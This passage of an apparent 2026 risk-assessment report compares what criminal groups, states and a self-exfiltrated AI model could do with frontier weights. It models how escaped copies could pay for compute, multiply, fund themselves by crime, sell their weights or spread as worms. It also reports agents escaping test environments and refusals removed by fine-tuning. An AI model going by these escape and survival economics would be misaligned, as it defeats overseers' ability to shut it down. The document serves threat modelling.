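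The United States has also tried to restrict Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), released a rule on remote access to these chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, a company that could not import a chip could often use it in a data centre abroad.

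According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from a restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The requirement also covers access through an intermediary, and chips already installed in a data centre that later starts providing such access. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) converts the threshold into about 750 H100 or H200 chips and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the restricted countries.

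A company that rented 750 H200s could run 46 copies of the illustrative model without crossing the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, so a thief with front companies might run more copies at unconnected sites, although suppliers are expected to check who owns their customers. The rule makes it harder for a state to match a large laboratory but would not stop it from running a stolen model. It has even less effect on a criminal group, which can rent 16 accelerators through a company registered in an unrestricted country.

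### Software, people and data

Free software for serving large models supports published designs, so a stolen model with an unpublished design may need new code. A leading state can assign a team to this work, a less capable state can probably find one, and a criminal group may have to hire someone. RAND's headcounts are of little help here because they cover the theft, and the hackers and spies who carry it out may not know how to run a model across two servers.

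Serving a stolen model on Chinese chips takes extra work. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unreliable and badly documented compared with Nvidia's, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. A thief with a choice would probably prefer Western chips too, since the model's developer may well have written the original code for them.

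RAND's headcounts are more useful for judging subject expertise, at least in hacking. An OC4 operation uses 100 people for a year, or 1,200 person-months, which is four times the specialist help the state had in the invented example. At OC5, RAND assumes expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. The people who broke into the developer could then use the model to help them attack a power grid. A developer that gave its testers a year of one specialist's time has tested very little of what such a team could do. The largest states can also draw on many more people than one operation needs. RAND notes that an FBI director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

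The categories give no such guidance for biology or chemistry. A leading state already has specialists and advanced laboratories, and a lesser state may have university or industrial laboratories. An ordinary ransomware gang has neither specialists nor laboratories, but the well-resourced terrorist organisations in OC3 might try to acquire both. A developer that assumes every group in OC3 is a gang of hackers could therefore underestimate these organisations.

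A developer's testers can easily overlook the private data a thief may hold, because they can't lawfully obtain much of it themselves. In testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) recalled Chinese thefts of US government personnel records and of data on about half of all Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. With such files, a model could write deceptive messages that mention a target's real employer, debts or security clearance. A test that limits the model to information from the public internet would not measure this ability.

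States can collect technical secrets too. Chinese regulations require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the software vulnerabilities they find to the government. A state that already has unpatched vulnerabilities doesn't need the stolen model to find new ones. It could use the model to choose targets or combine known weaknesses into an attack. Criminals can buy leaked passwords and personal records, but rarely have anything comparable to a government's collection.

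### Time and secrecy

A ransomware gang has to contact its victims to get paid, which gives investigators a lead. A state can work on one target for years without revealing itself. According to RAND, most advanced persistent threats, the long-running intrusions typical of state-backed hackers, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

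The need for secrecy also limits what a thief can do. A state that wants to hide the theft has a reason to avoid foreign data centres, whose operators might notice the model or have to answer questions about their customers. It would then depend on chips at home, which for China means Huawei's or any Western ones it has managed to import. A state with no chip industry would have to smuggle in a few servers or rent them under a false name. Either could work for sixteen accelerators, but several thousand would be difficult to hide.

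### What the thief does not get

A file of weights does not include the training data, records of the developer's experiments, the software that runs the model for millions of customers, or the developer's next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast weights, which a thief can use at once, with research methods, which let a thief build and improve its own models for years.

A thief who has the weights may also learn some of the developer's secrets. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on thieves' possible motives, Banerjee says that the weights reveal the model's architecture but not much else about how the developer built it. If the developer trained the model on internal company documents, however, a thief might get trade secrets by asking the model. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the company's secrets as well. A commenter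 on the post doubted that current models could describe how their developers trained them, but thought that a thief might work out some of the training data from the weights.

Training data may be the least exclusive of these assets because, as RAND points out, developers often collect it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A leading state could assemble much of it without stealing it.

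Lacking the developer's serving systems raises the thief's costs. Developers use many techniques to make a model answer faster and on fewer chips, and a thief without them gets less work out of the same hardware. The thief may also lack the developer's best agent software. If the developer tested the model with that software, the model had better software in those tests than it would have in the thief's first attempts. But a capable team can write its own agent software over time.

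### What thieves want

The resources a thief would commit depend on why it wanted the model. Banerjee doubts that a public service built on stolen weights would make money. A state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and it lacks the savings from serving a very large number of customers. It might do better with an unreleased model, but Banerjee expects that the developer would then release its own best model and undercut the thief.

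A public service would also expose the theft. A developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into the suspicious service.

Banerjee's argument is convincing when applied to ordinary customers, who would have little reason to pay more for an illegal copy. It is weaker for customers who want a model that never refuses. A criminal group might run a small service for them at a high price, and 16 accelerators could be enough to start it. The service would still have to compete with open-weight models that others have fine-tuned to stop refusing.

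Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that can speed up AI research. In a hypothetical case, a country that is behind steals a future model that makes research five times as fast and uses it to overtake the developer. A shortage of chips would hinder this use most, since the thief would want to run many copies of the model and the experiments they proposed. A developer worried about this motive should consider the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2.

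Military and intelligence uses generally need less computing. Banerjee lists mass surveillance, biological terrorism and weapons development as possible uses once a thief has removed the model's safeguards. Surveillance of a whole population would need many copies, but a weapons programme might need only a few for its scientists. Criminals could use a model for fraud or extortion. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that weaker attackers will steal frontier weights, and worries more about states in any case. The security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic fit this view of weaker attackers only roughly, because a company slightly below SL3 cannot count on stopping the strongest criminal groups.

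A thief might also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that another state might pay more than $100 million, but gives reasons to doubt it: the buyer would learn little about research, could not run a profitable public service, and might soon get a similar open-weight model free. Even a less profitable sale would matter for a capability assessment, because a criminal group that cannot use the model for anything dangerous can still pass it to a state that can. A developer that has identified the thief as a gang of ten therefore still has to consider who might buy from them.

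Activists might publish the weights because they believe AI models should be free to all. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to do so because revealing the theft would harm its diplomatic relations. If anyone did publish them, the developer would have to compare its findings with the resources of every possible user, including the most capable state.

### How fast stolen weights lose value

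A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief improves it, while competitors keep releasing better ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that leading Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, according to ServerNews. If that gap persists, a Chinese thief who takes the best American model gets it roughly half a year before Chinese companies could supply one as good. The gain is similar for a country without its own AI industry once Chinese companies release their weights, since it could use those instead.

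More efficient training shortens the advantage further. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, a developer could train an equivalent of the stolen model two years later with an eighth of the computing power.

These figures measure a thief's lead over other developers, which is what matters in commercial or strategic competition, but not the harm the model can do. A model that can guide a chemist through making a toxin can still do so after its developer has released better ones. In hacking, an old model may fail against systems it could once have broken into, because defenders repair vulnerabilities, often with the help of newer models. A developer should therefore be slower to treat a stolen model as obsolete when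 the danger is biological than when it is hacking.

A stolen model is also most valuable in the first months, while it is still ahead of everything publicly available. A thief who remains undetected in the developer's network for two years can use the model during those months and may be able to take its successors too.

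## Estimates of what a model that copied itself out can obtain

A model that copies itself out has only its weights, the skills it learned in training and one host, whereas a thief adds chips, money and staff to the stolen file. If the host has too few accelerators, the model has to find enough hardware to run one copy before it can act. The illustrative 2-trillion-parameter model would need 16 accelerators, the same number a thief would need to run it. They provide about 11,700 chip-hours a month, slightly more than the hypothetical escaped model had in the earlier table.

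Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Because there is no recorded case to measure, estimates of an escaped model's resources combine real prices and test results with guesses about how long a copy would last.

Before it leaves, the model could collect passwords, open outside accounts, or copy its agent software and some company documents along with the weights. It would have to do this under the developer's monitoring, so longer preparation gives the developer more chances to notice.

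### Accelerators, money, identities and people

The first host belongs to somebody else, who may switch it off at any time, so to last, the copy needs a second place to run. It can rent one or break into one. Renting requires money and usually a name. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a study of AI agents that could fund their own operation, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent has trouble getting a bank account because it has no legal identity. Cryptocurrency removes part of this obstacle, because whoever has the key controls the money, and some compute providers accept it.

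Ordering servers is probably easier than paying for them or keeping them. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) describes software agents that buy ordinary servers with bitcoin and start copies of themselves, following economic settings that each copy inherits from its parent. The project ran this code on replicas of the Bitcoin network and a server market. Ordinary servers cost far less than 16 accelerators, however. In 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, leading models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies on it and keep their access.

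*AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024), a sceptical essay, lists freelance writing, software development, affiliate marketing and bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws) as possible sources of income. A single bounty can pay tens of thousands of dollars. Such work is legal in itself, but the copy would probably have to do it under a false or borrowed name. It could also make money illegally in the ways human criminals do, mainly through fraud, extortion and theft.

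A copy also needs people for physical tasks, such as collecting a parcel or working in a laboratory, and for anything that requires a person's signature. Each helper it pays or deceives is a possible witness, and one who realized they were working for an escaped model could report it or take control of it.

### When copies multiply

Qu and colleagues set out two conditions. An agent can fund itself if its expected revenue covers its running costs, including computing, outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. A group of copies persists if new ones start faster than people shut existing ones down. When copies have to pay for their hardware, these conditions are connected, because a copy can start another only with money it has saved.

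Suppose a copy earns r dollars an hour, costs c dollars an hour to run, and lasts L hours on average. If starting a new copy takes K dollars, copies multiply only if

L × (r − c) > K.

At $3 per accelerator-hour, the illustrative copy costs $48 an hour. If it earns $60 an hour, it saves $12. Starting another copy requires a month's rent in advance, about $35,000 (730 hours × $48), and saving that takes 2,920 hours, or four months. If copies last less than four months on average, their number shrinks, even though each makes a profit while it runs.

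This calculation assumes that the copies pool their savings. If each copy saves separately and loses its savings when somebody shuts it down, and shutdowns happen at random, copies must last nearly six months on average (4 ÷ ln 2). The figure is higher because many are shut down with half a month's rent saved. Qu and colleagues describe both arrangements and note that a shared wallet creates a central point of control. Anyone who froze it could leave all the copies unable to pay their rent.

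The table starts with 100 copies and gives the number left after a year, with pooled savings and the same $48 running cost.

| Earnings per hour | Time to fund one new copy | Average life 2 months | Average life 6 months | Average life 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 24 months | 0 | 22 | 61 |
| $54 | 8 months | 1 | 61 | 165 |
| $60 | 4 months | 5 | 272 | 739 |
| $72 | 2 months | 100 | 5,460 | 14,841 |

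For copies that last six months, raising earnings by a third, from $54 to $72, turns a slow decline into 55-fold growth. No evaluator could currently estimate an escaped model's income to within a third. The largest projections are also unrealistic because nearly 15,000 copies would need about 237,000 accelerators, twice as many as Epoch AI estimated for the Horinger data centre. Long before that, the copies would be competing with each other for chips and customers, and so many of them would be hard to overlook, so earnings and average life should both fall as the number of copies grows.

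### Rents and earnings in late 2026

The assumed rent of $3 is now below the median market price. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median on-demand prices for November 2026 of $3.92 an hour for an H100 and $4.61 for an H200. Sixteen H200s at the median price cost about $74 an hour, so a copy earning $60 an hour would lose $14 an hour and could not fund a successor however long it ran. Even 16 of the cheaper H100s, which have too little memory for this model unless it is compressed, would cost nearly $63 an hour.

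Prices vary so much between providers that the median is a poor guide to what the copy would pay. Sarı found H200s for between $2.09 and $13.78 per chip-hour. At the lowest price, the copy would cost $33 an hour to run and could fund another in under six weeks, provided the listing was real and had 16 chips free. Interruptible rentals of chips of that generation cost a little over half as much as ordinary ones, but the provider can take the machines back at any time.

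Chips have also become scarcer. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a surge in demand for rented accelerators earlier in the year. H200 rents rose 160% and H100 rents 35% between January and October, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. In a shortage, providers can prefer customers with long contracts and a credit history, which an escaped model lacks.

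The best evidence on how much a self-exfiltrated model could earn comes from the Remote Labor Index, where agents attempt real freelance projects and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a success rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the best model tested. The Decoder reported that the top score had been 2.5% eight months earlier and that the index's 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

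If clients paid only for work of professional standard, and the model did equally well on cheap and expensive projects, Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and other models up to $50. If each model spent its whole allowance, Fable 5 would lose $55 per attempt and would need a success rate of 25% to break even. Claude Opus 4.8, with a success rate of 8.3% and a $50 allowance, would almost exactly break even.

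Those allowances paid for tokens at the developer's prices, whereas an escaped copy pays for hardware and can work on many projects at once. To earn $60 an hour at Fable 5's success rate, it would have to attempt about 15 projects a day, and clients would reject 13 of them. A freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients. Newer models may do better. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI models on tasks from their own research group's regular work, and the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. That score includes partial credit, though, and a client might pay nothing for a job that is two-thirds done.

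Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. In one of their examples, an agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. That would cover about 2% of the illustrative copy's rent. But they also note that the model MiniMax M2.5 reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. At that cost, the same income would leave a surplus of 19 cents an hour, enough to pay for a second month-long rental after about five months.

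Cheap inference therefore helps small models most. Developers usually worry about the dangerous abilities of their largest model, which would lose some of those abilities if it were made small. Rohlf notes that an agent short of money could accept lower precision in order to run for longer. Fitting the illustrative model onto eight accelerators would halve its rent, but it could take on fewer paying jobs at once.

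### Computing that the model does not pay for

A copy that breaks into other people's machines does not need to rent its own. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, which runs open-weight language models on the computers it has taken over. Each new infection costs the attacker nothing, so c and K in the growth condition fall to almost zero. Growth then depends on whether each copy takes over at least one more suitable machine, on average, before somebody removes it.

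Machines suitable for a large model are scarce. The owner of 16 H200s could rent them out for about $74 an hour, and so would have good reason to investigate unexplained use. When an experimental agent trained by researchers associated with Alibaba diverted its accelerators to mining cryptocurrency, the cloud provider's firewall detected the activity, according to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*.

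Household devices are plentiful and poorly secured, but they have little computing power. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on models that might spread without data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that 15 Android TV boxes, costing about $55 each, together ran a 26-billion-parameter model at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a task of one million tokens would take a month. Models small enough for such devices could not reliably copy themselves, and the one open-weight model that completed a simplified version of the whole process was far too big to run on them.

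Anthropic projected that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could gain the ability needed to self-replicate by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). In the Otago Daily Times' *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post, while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought it possible but not certain that models would spread by themselves.

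File size, which some critics also cite as a barrier, is a serious obstacle to a large model spreading between home computers but a minor one for a copy moving between rented servers. Transferring 2 terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second, a common speed between data centres, and more than nine days over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second.

Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices) at Georgia Tech, suggests in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the attacker would instead put a small coordinating program on each device and keep the model elsewhere. That would get around the devices' limited computing power, but the model would again depend on a few large machines that somebody could find and switch off. Bailey thinks AI will change the economics of attack and defence more than it adds new kinds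 of attack, and that well-secured devices will still resist it.

### Could an escaped model keep itself going?

Some people make the modest claim that a model about as able as a competent software engineer could keep running somewhere without ever rivalling a large company. They concede that governments might deny it most of the world's chips and that it would fall further behind over time. But they expect some companies in some countries to rent it chips without asking many questions, and they compare a scattered population of copies to hacker networks and insurgencies, which states have rarely eliminated. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in its discussion of rogue agents, also warns that there is no single off switch once an agent has spread beyond the machines it started on.

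The main reply is that copies become easier to find the more they do, and that governments could restrict payments for computing even if they could not stop the crimes that raised the money. Current models are also weaker in the abilities that determine how long a copy lasts. METR (2026) found that AI agents performed significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries. Copies with the same weights also tend to make the same mistakes, so an investigator who finds one may learn how to find the others. This weakens the comparison with insurgencies, whose members don't all think alike.

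Estimates of growth also assume that the model is willing to multiply. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that current systems may lack lasting motives to replicate. A copy that finished the task it escaped to do, or spent its surplus on that task, would not multiply however much it earned.

Rohlf thought in 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, and complained that fears of it rarely drew on computer science or economics. Rohlf conceded that lawful work would probably pay for the computing an agent needed to run and replicate, though not for training new models. The main reason for doubt was that no model at the time could exploit unfamiliar systems well enough or earn and manage money by itself. Rohlf also expected well-designed isolation to contain agents.

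The first half of that premise is out of date. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape is weaker evidence against Rohlf's confidence in isolation, since Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that the security of the test environments had been extremely lax. It is still unclear whether a model can earn and manage enough money. The freelance results suggest that lawful income nearly covers costs for some models and falls well short for others.

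Crime could cover a copy's hardware costs many times over. Rohlf put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent hardware for 143 copies for a month. Even a tenth of that would pay for 14. Rohlf adds that the threat of arrest, which deters some human criminals, would not deter a model. Police can still seize servers and trace payments, so crime raises a copy's earnings but shortens its life. In the table, a copy that raised its earnings from $54 an hour to $72 would gain nothing overall if its average life dropped from twelve months to two. A single large ransom early on could change that, because a copy that can pay for a hundred others in its first week does not need to last four months.

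*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a short post, extends this point to self-improvement. It argues that an escaped model has to hide, gather resources and improve itself, and that each task interferes with the others. Training a better version takes a great deal of computing, which is hard to conceal. A commenter objected that several AI start-ups keep their training runs secret, and the reply was that their data-centre suppliers presumably know who the customers are.

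The post compares an escaped model to a start-up with extra burdens, and critics who stress competition make a similar comparison. An escaped model has to buy computing in the same market as companies and governments that run larger models. It also has to sell its work to clients who can go straight to those companies. A developer saves money by serving millions of customers, so it can charge prices at which the copy would lose money. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelance work is already shifting as clients use AI themselves. Strong open-weight models add to the competition, because anybody can use them to offer services without having to hide.

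This is a good argument against lawful income as a lasting basis for growth. It is much weaker against income from crime, because the large developers do not knowingly offer their models for that, and it does not apply to stolen computing. Human criminals with open-weight models would still compete for the same victims. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* predicts that even people with few resources may soon be able to launch self-replicating agents. If many do, defenders will fix the easiest weaknesses sooner, but investigators will find it harder to tell an escaped model's attacks from ordinary ones.

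Xu gives a different reply in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman. Xu compares an escaped model to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million. Even if the employee's money doubled relative to the fund's every year, catching up would take 13 years. But an employee who knows the fund's trading strategies could sell them to other funds, and they might be worth a tenth of the whole business. An escaped model could similarly sell its own weights.

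In Xu's example, a company spends a trillion dollars training a model, and a monopoly on it is worth one to three times that. A rival who bought the weights would expect to win 10% to 50% of the market, and competition would halve the total profits. Xu concludes that the rival might pay between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion. The upper figure leaves out the halving, which would reduce it to $750 billion.

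Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June 2026, and 1% of that would rent hardware for nearly 24,000 copies for a year. But investors in a developer pay for its customers, staff, computing and future models as well as its current weights, which would lose commercial value as quickly as stolen ones do. An escaped model would also have trouble selling its weights, because a buyer would want to test them before paying. Once the buyer had them, it would have no need to pay, and the model could not sue.

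So Xu's argument does not show that an escaped model would obtain a noticeable share of the world's wealth under present conditions. It matters more for the model's survival, which would take little money. A buyer who paid $1 million for the weights, a tiny fraction of what they cost to produce, would cover a month's rent for 28 copies and become a second holder.

The 2026 evidence as a whole makes a small, persistent population of copies more plausible than Rohlf judged in 2024. The copies would most likely be funded by crime or run on stolen machines. To grow to the scale of a large developer, they would have to earn a lot and survive for a long time at the same time, and activities that increase earnings tend to reduce survival, and vice versa.

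### The three holders compared

An escaped model starts with about as much computing power as a small criminal group. The model can spend its whole surplus on more hardware, while the group has to support its members, but those members can open a bank account or go to an address in person. A state has more of almost everything than either, and only a state can expect to keep a copy running for years without the police looking for it. The table describes typical cases at the outset.

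| Resource | Self-exfiltrated model | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One host; more only by renting or breaking in | One rented copy for a small group, several for a large one | Potentially thousands of copies, at the expense of other work |
| Money | No assured income | Under $500,000 a year for most groups, millions for larger ones | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for cyber operations |
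| Expertise | The model's own skills, the same in every copy | A few hackers, seldom scientists | Hundreds of specialists in many fields |
| Private data | What it took when it left or steals later | Leaked passwords and personal records | Intelligence files and undisclosed software vulnerabilities |
| Legal identity | None of its own | Real people and front companies | Official bodies, companies and cover identities |
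| Physical facilities | None without human help | Usually none | Laboratories and equipment for testing attacks |
| Time | Until its money runs out or somebody finds it | Usually weeks or months before it wants payment | Years |
| Network access | Whatever its host allows | Ordinary internet access and some hacked systems | Ordinary access and long-term footholds in foreign networks |
| Freedom from monitoring | No developer oversight, but hosts, payment firms and police may notice it | No developer oversight, but police may be investigating | No developer oversight and little risk at home, though foreign agencies may be watching |

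## Experiments on how a holder's resources change measured capability

Researchers can use open-weight models in place of stolen ones to test how a thief's resources change what a model can do. Like a thief with a stolen closed model, they can fine-tune an open-weight model, connect it to any tools, and run it on a problem for as long as they can pay for chips.

The open-weight model that stands in for a stolen one is usually weaker than the model a thief would want. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),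 placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest closed models.

### Improving a hacking agent for $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with a budget of eight H100 GPU-hours, costing less than $36. The attacker has an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, but no stronger model to learn from and no human hints. The researchers tested the agent on capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises from a competition for high-school students, in which it has to break into or decode something to find a hidden piece of text, and so can check at once whether it has succeeded. They used 54 exercises to develop improvements and kept 36 for the final test.

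They tried five ways of getting more out of the model:

- starting again from scratch after a failure;
- allowing more steps in each attempt;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the agent software around it.

At the start, the agent solved 58% of the test exercises in a single attempt of up to 20 steps. Within the $36 budget, the best method, rewriting the instructions, raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%. Fine-tuning also helped, although the researchers had only 33 successful attempts to train on. When they trained for twice as long, the agent's attempts became more alike, so a second or third try added less.

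The starting figure counts one attempt, however, while the improved figure allows several. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded runs, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them is a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, one attempt has a 25% chance and four attempts have a chance of about 75%, though the model is no better. A thief can use this advantage against a target that can be copied, such as a program whose flaws the thief looks for in private. A login page that locks the account after a few failures may allow only one serious try. Against such targets, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which Wei and colleagues found takes more computing. Extra attempts and extra steps also brought smaller and smaller gains, partly because the agent tended to get stuck repeating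 the same command.

The work would cost more with a large stolen model. Eight accelerator-hours would run the illustrative 2-trillion-parameter model for only half an hour. But RAND's OC2 attacker, a single professional hacker, could afford the work even if it cost a hundred times as much, or $3,600.

### Fine-tuning with a budget in the millions

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imitated a much richer attacker, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). This attacker has machine-learning experts, specialist data, good software for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch.

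The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it worse at general science questions. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist material, including laboratory protocols where it had to find errors that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 CTF exercises.

The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing to answer. On questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version passed the rough expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version remained below experts at finding errors in protocols. OpenAI's closed model o3 beat it on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and lost that one by one point. In tests run with the non-profit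 SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an earlier open-weight model.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the biological risk from existing open-weight models. They did not fine-tune those other models. Doing so would probably have narrowed or erased gpt-oss's lead.

Hacking scores hardly changed. On professional-level exercises, the gain was within the margin of error, and in five simulated networks every model failed completely unless given hints. Removing refusals could not help because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from the models' general weaknesses as agents, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

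Wei and colleagues achieved a large gain with $36, while OpenAI's far better-equipped team achieved almost none. Some of the difference arose because Wei and colleagues used easier exercises and counted repeated attempts. OpenAI had also put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning as an agent before release, so its team, playing the attacker, was mostly repeating work the developer had done. A thief who steals a thoroughly trained model may likewise gain little from training it further, at least in hacking.

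Such a thief could still make many attempts. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated that 367 attempts per exercise would raise the success rate on professional-level CTFs to 75%. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching open-source code in private, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

The results are not an upper bound on what a state could do. The training set contained no real zero-days (attacks on vulnerabilities that the software's makers don't know about), although a state may have a collection of them. The agent software was simple, and the team did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But the team used OpenAI's own training software, which a thief might not have, so the results may overstate what a criminal group could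 do.

No published study appears to have repeated this exercise on the leading open-weight models of 2026. The later evidence is mostly about refusals. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an independent evaluation of Kimi K2.5, in which less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of an expert's work cut refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%. That experiment didn't measure any new ability. When AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, it made no special effort at elicitation and warned that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

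### Computation allowed per attempt

A holder can also let the model work for longer without changing its weights. The AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how the scores of 12 closed models rose with the number of tokens they could use. Budgets went up to 100 million tokens per attempt. When a run became too long for the model to take in at once, software replaced the older parts with a summary. The models could also revise and resubmit their answers.

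The researchers plotted the share of attempts that had succeeded by each point in the budget. To judge whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget, or cap, they used the last doubling:

g = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2.

Here g is the rate of improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as levelling off if g was below 1. That threshold is low, since a curve that gained just over 0.3 points in the last doubling of tokens would count as still rising.

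| Test | Subject | Largest budget (million tokens) | Average gain over the usual budget (points) | Curves still rising at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF exercises | Hacking | 50 | Not calculated | All ten models |
| The Last Ones | Attack on a simulated company network | 100 | Not calculated | Three of five models |
| TerminalBench | Software tasks | 10 | 1.3 | All six models |
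| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 30 | 0.3 | Some models |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 10 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer models |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 5 | 11.9 | Some models |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 10 | 0.3 | None |

The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Two models' curves levelled off on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the older model, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newer Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

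Other AISI work suggests that the gains in hacking are large. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models on their own private tasks. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

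AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect by the model's *time horizon*, how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls below 80%. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

Hacking performance mostly keeps improving with larger token budgets across the range tested, so a richer holder could probably do more than the evaluators saw. But if each doubling of the budget continues to add the same amount, each equal gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes a little over four doublings. A state that then used a thousand times as many tokens per attempt would add about ten more doublings. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds that far.

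The tested budgets are also small compared with what thieves can afford. An attempt limited to 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. A thief's costs would differ somewhat because they would be paying for hardware, but at $10 an attempt, even RAND's hobbyist, with up to $1,000, could make as many as 100 attempts. A developer that stops its hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens has not tested what an amateur could do with the model.

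Irregular's measure of *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, helps show how much different thieves might spend on each attempt. Suppose that $2 attempts succeed 2% of the time, $10 attempts 20% and $100 attempts 25%. The cost per success is then $100, $50 and $400 respectively. A criminal group with many possible victims would choose the $10 attempts and move on after a failure. A state that wants to get into one particular network might pay for the $100 attempts, because the extra five percentage points are worth more to it than the money. In tests by AISI and Irregular, the cost per success also fell at first and then rose as budgets grew.

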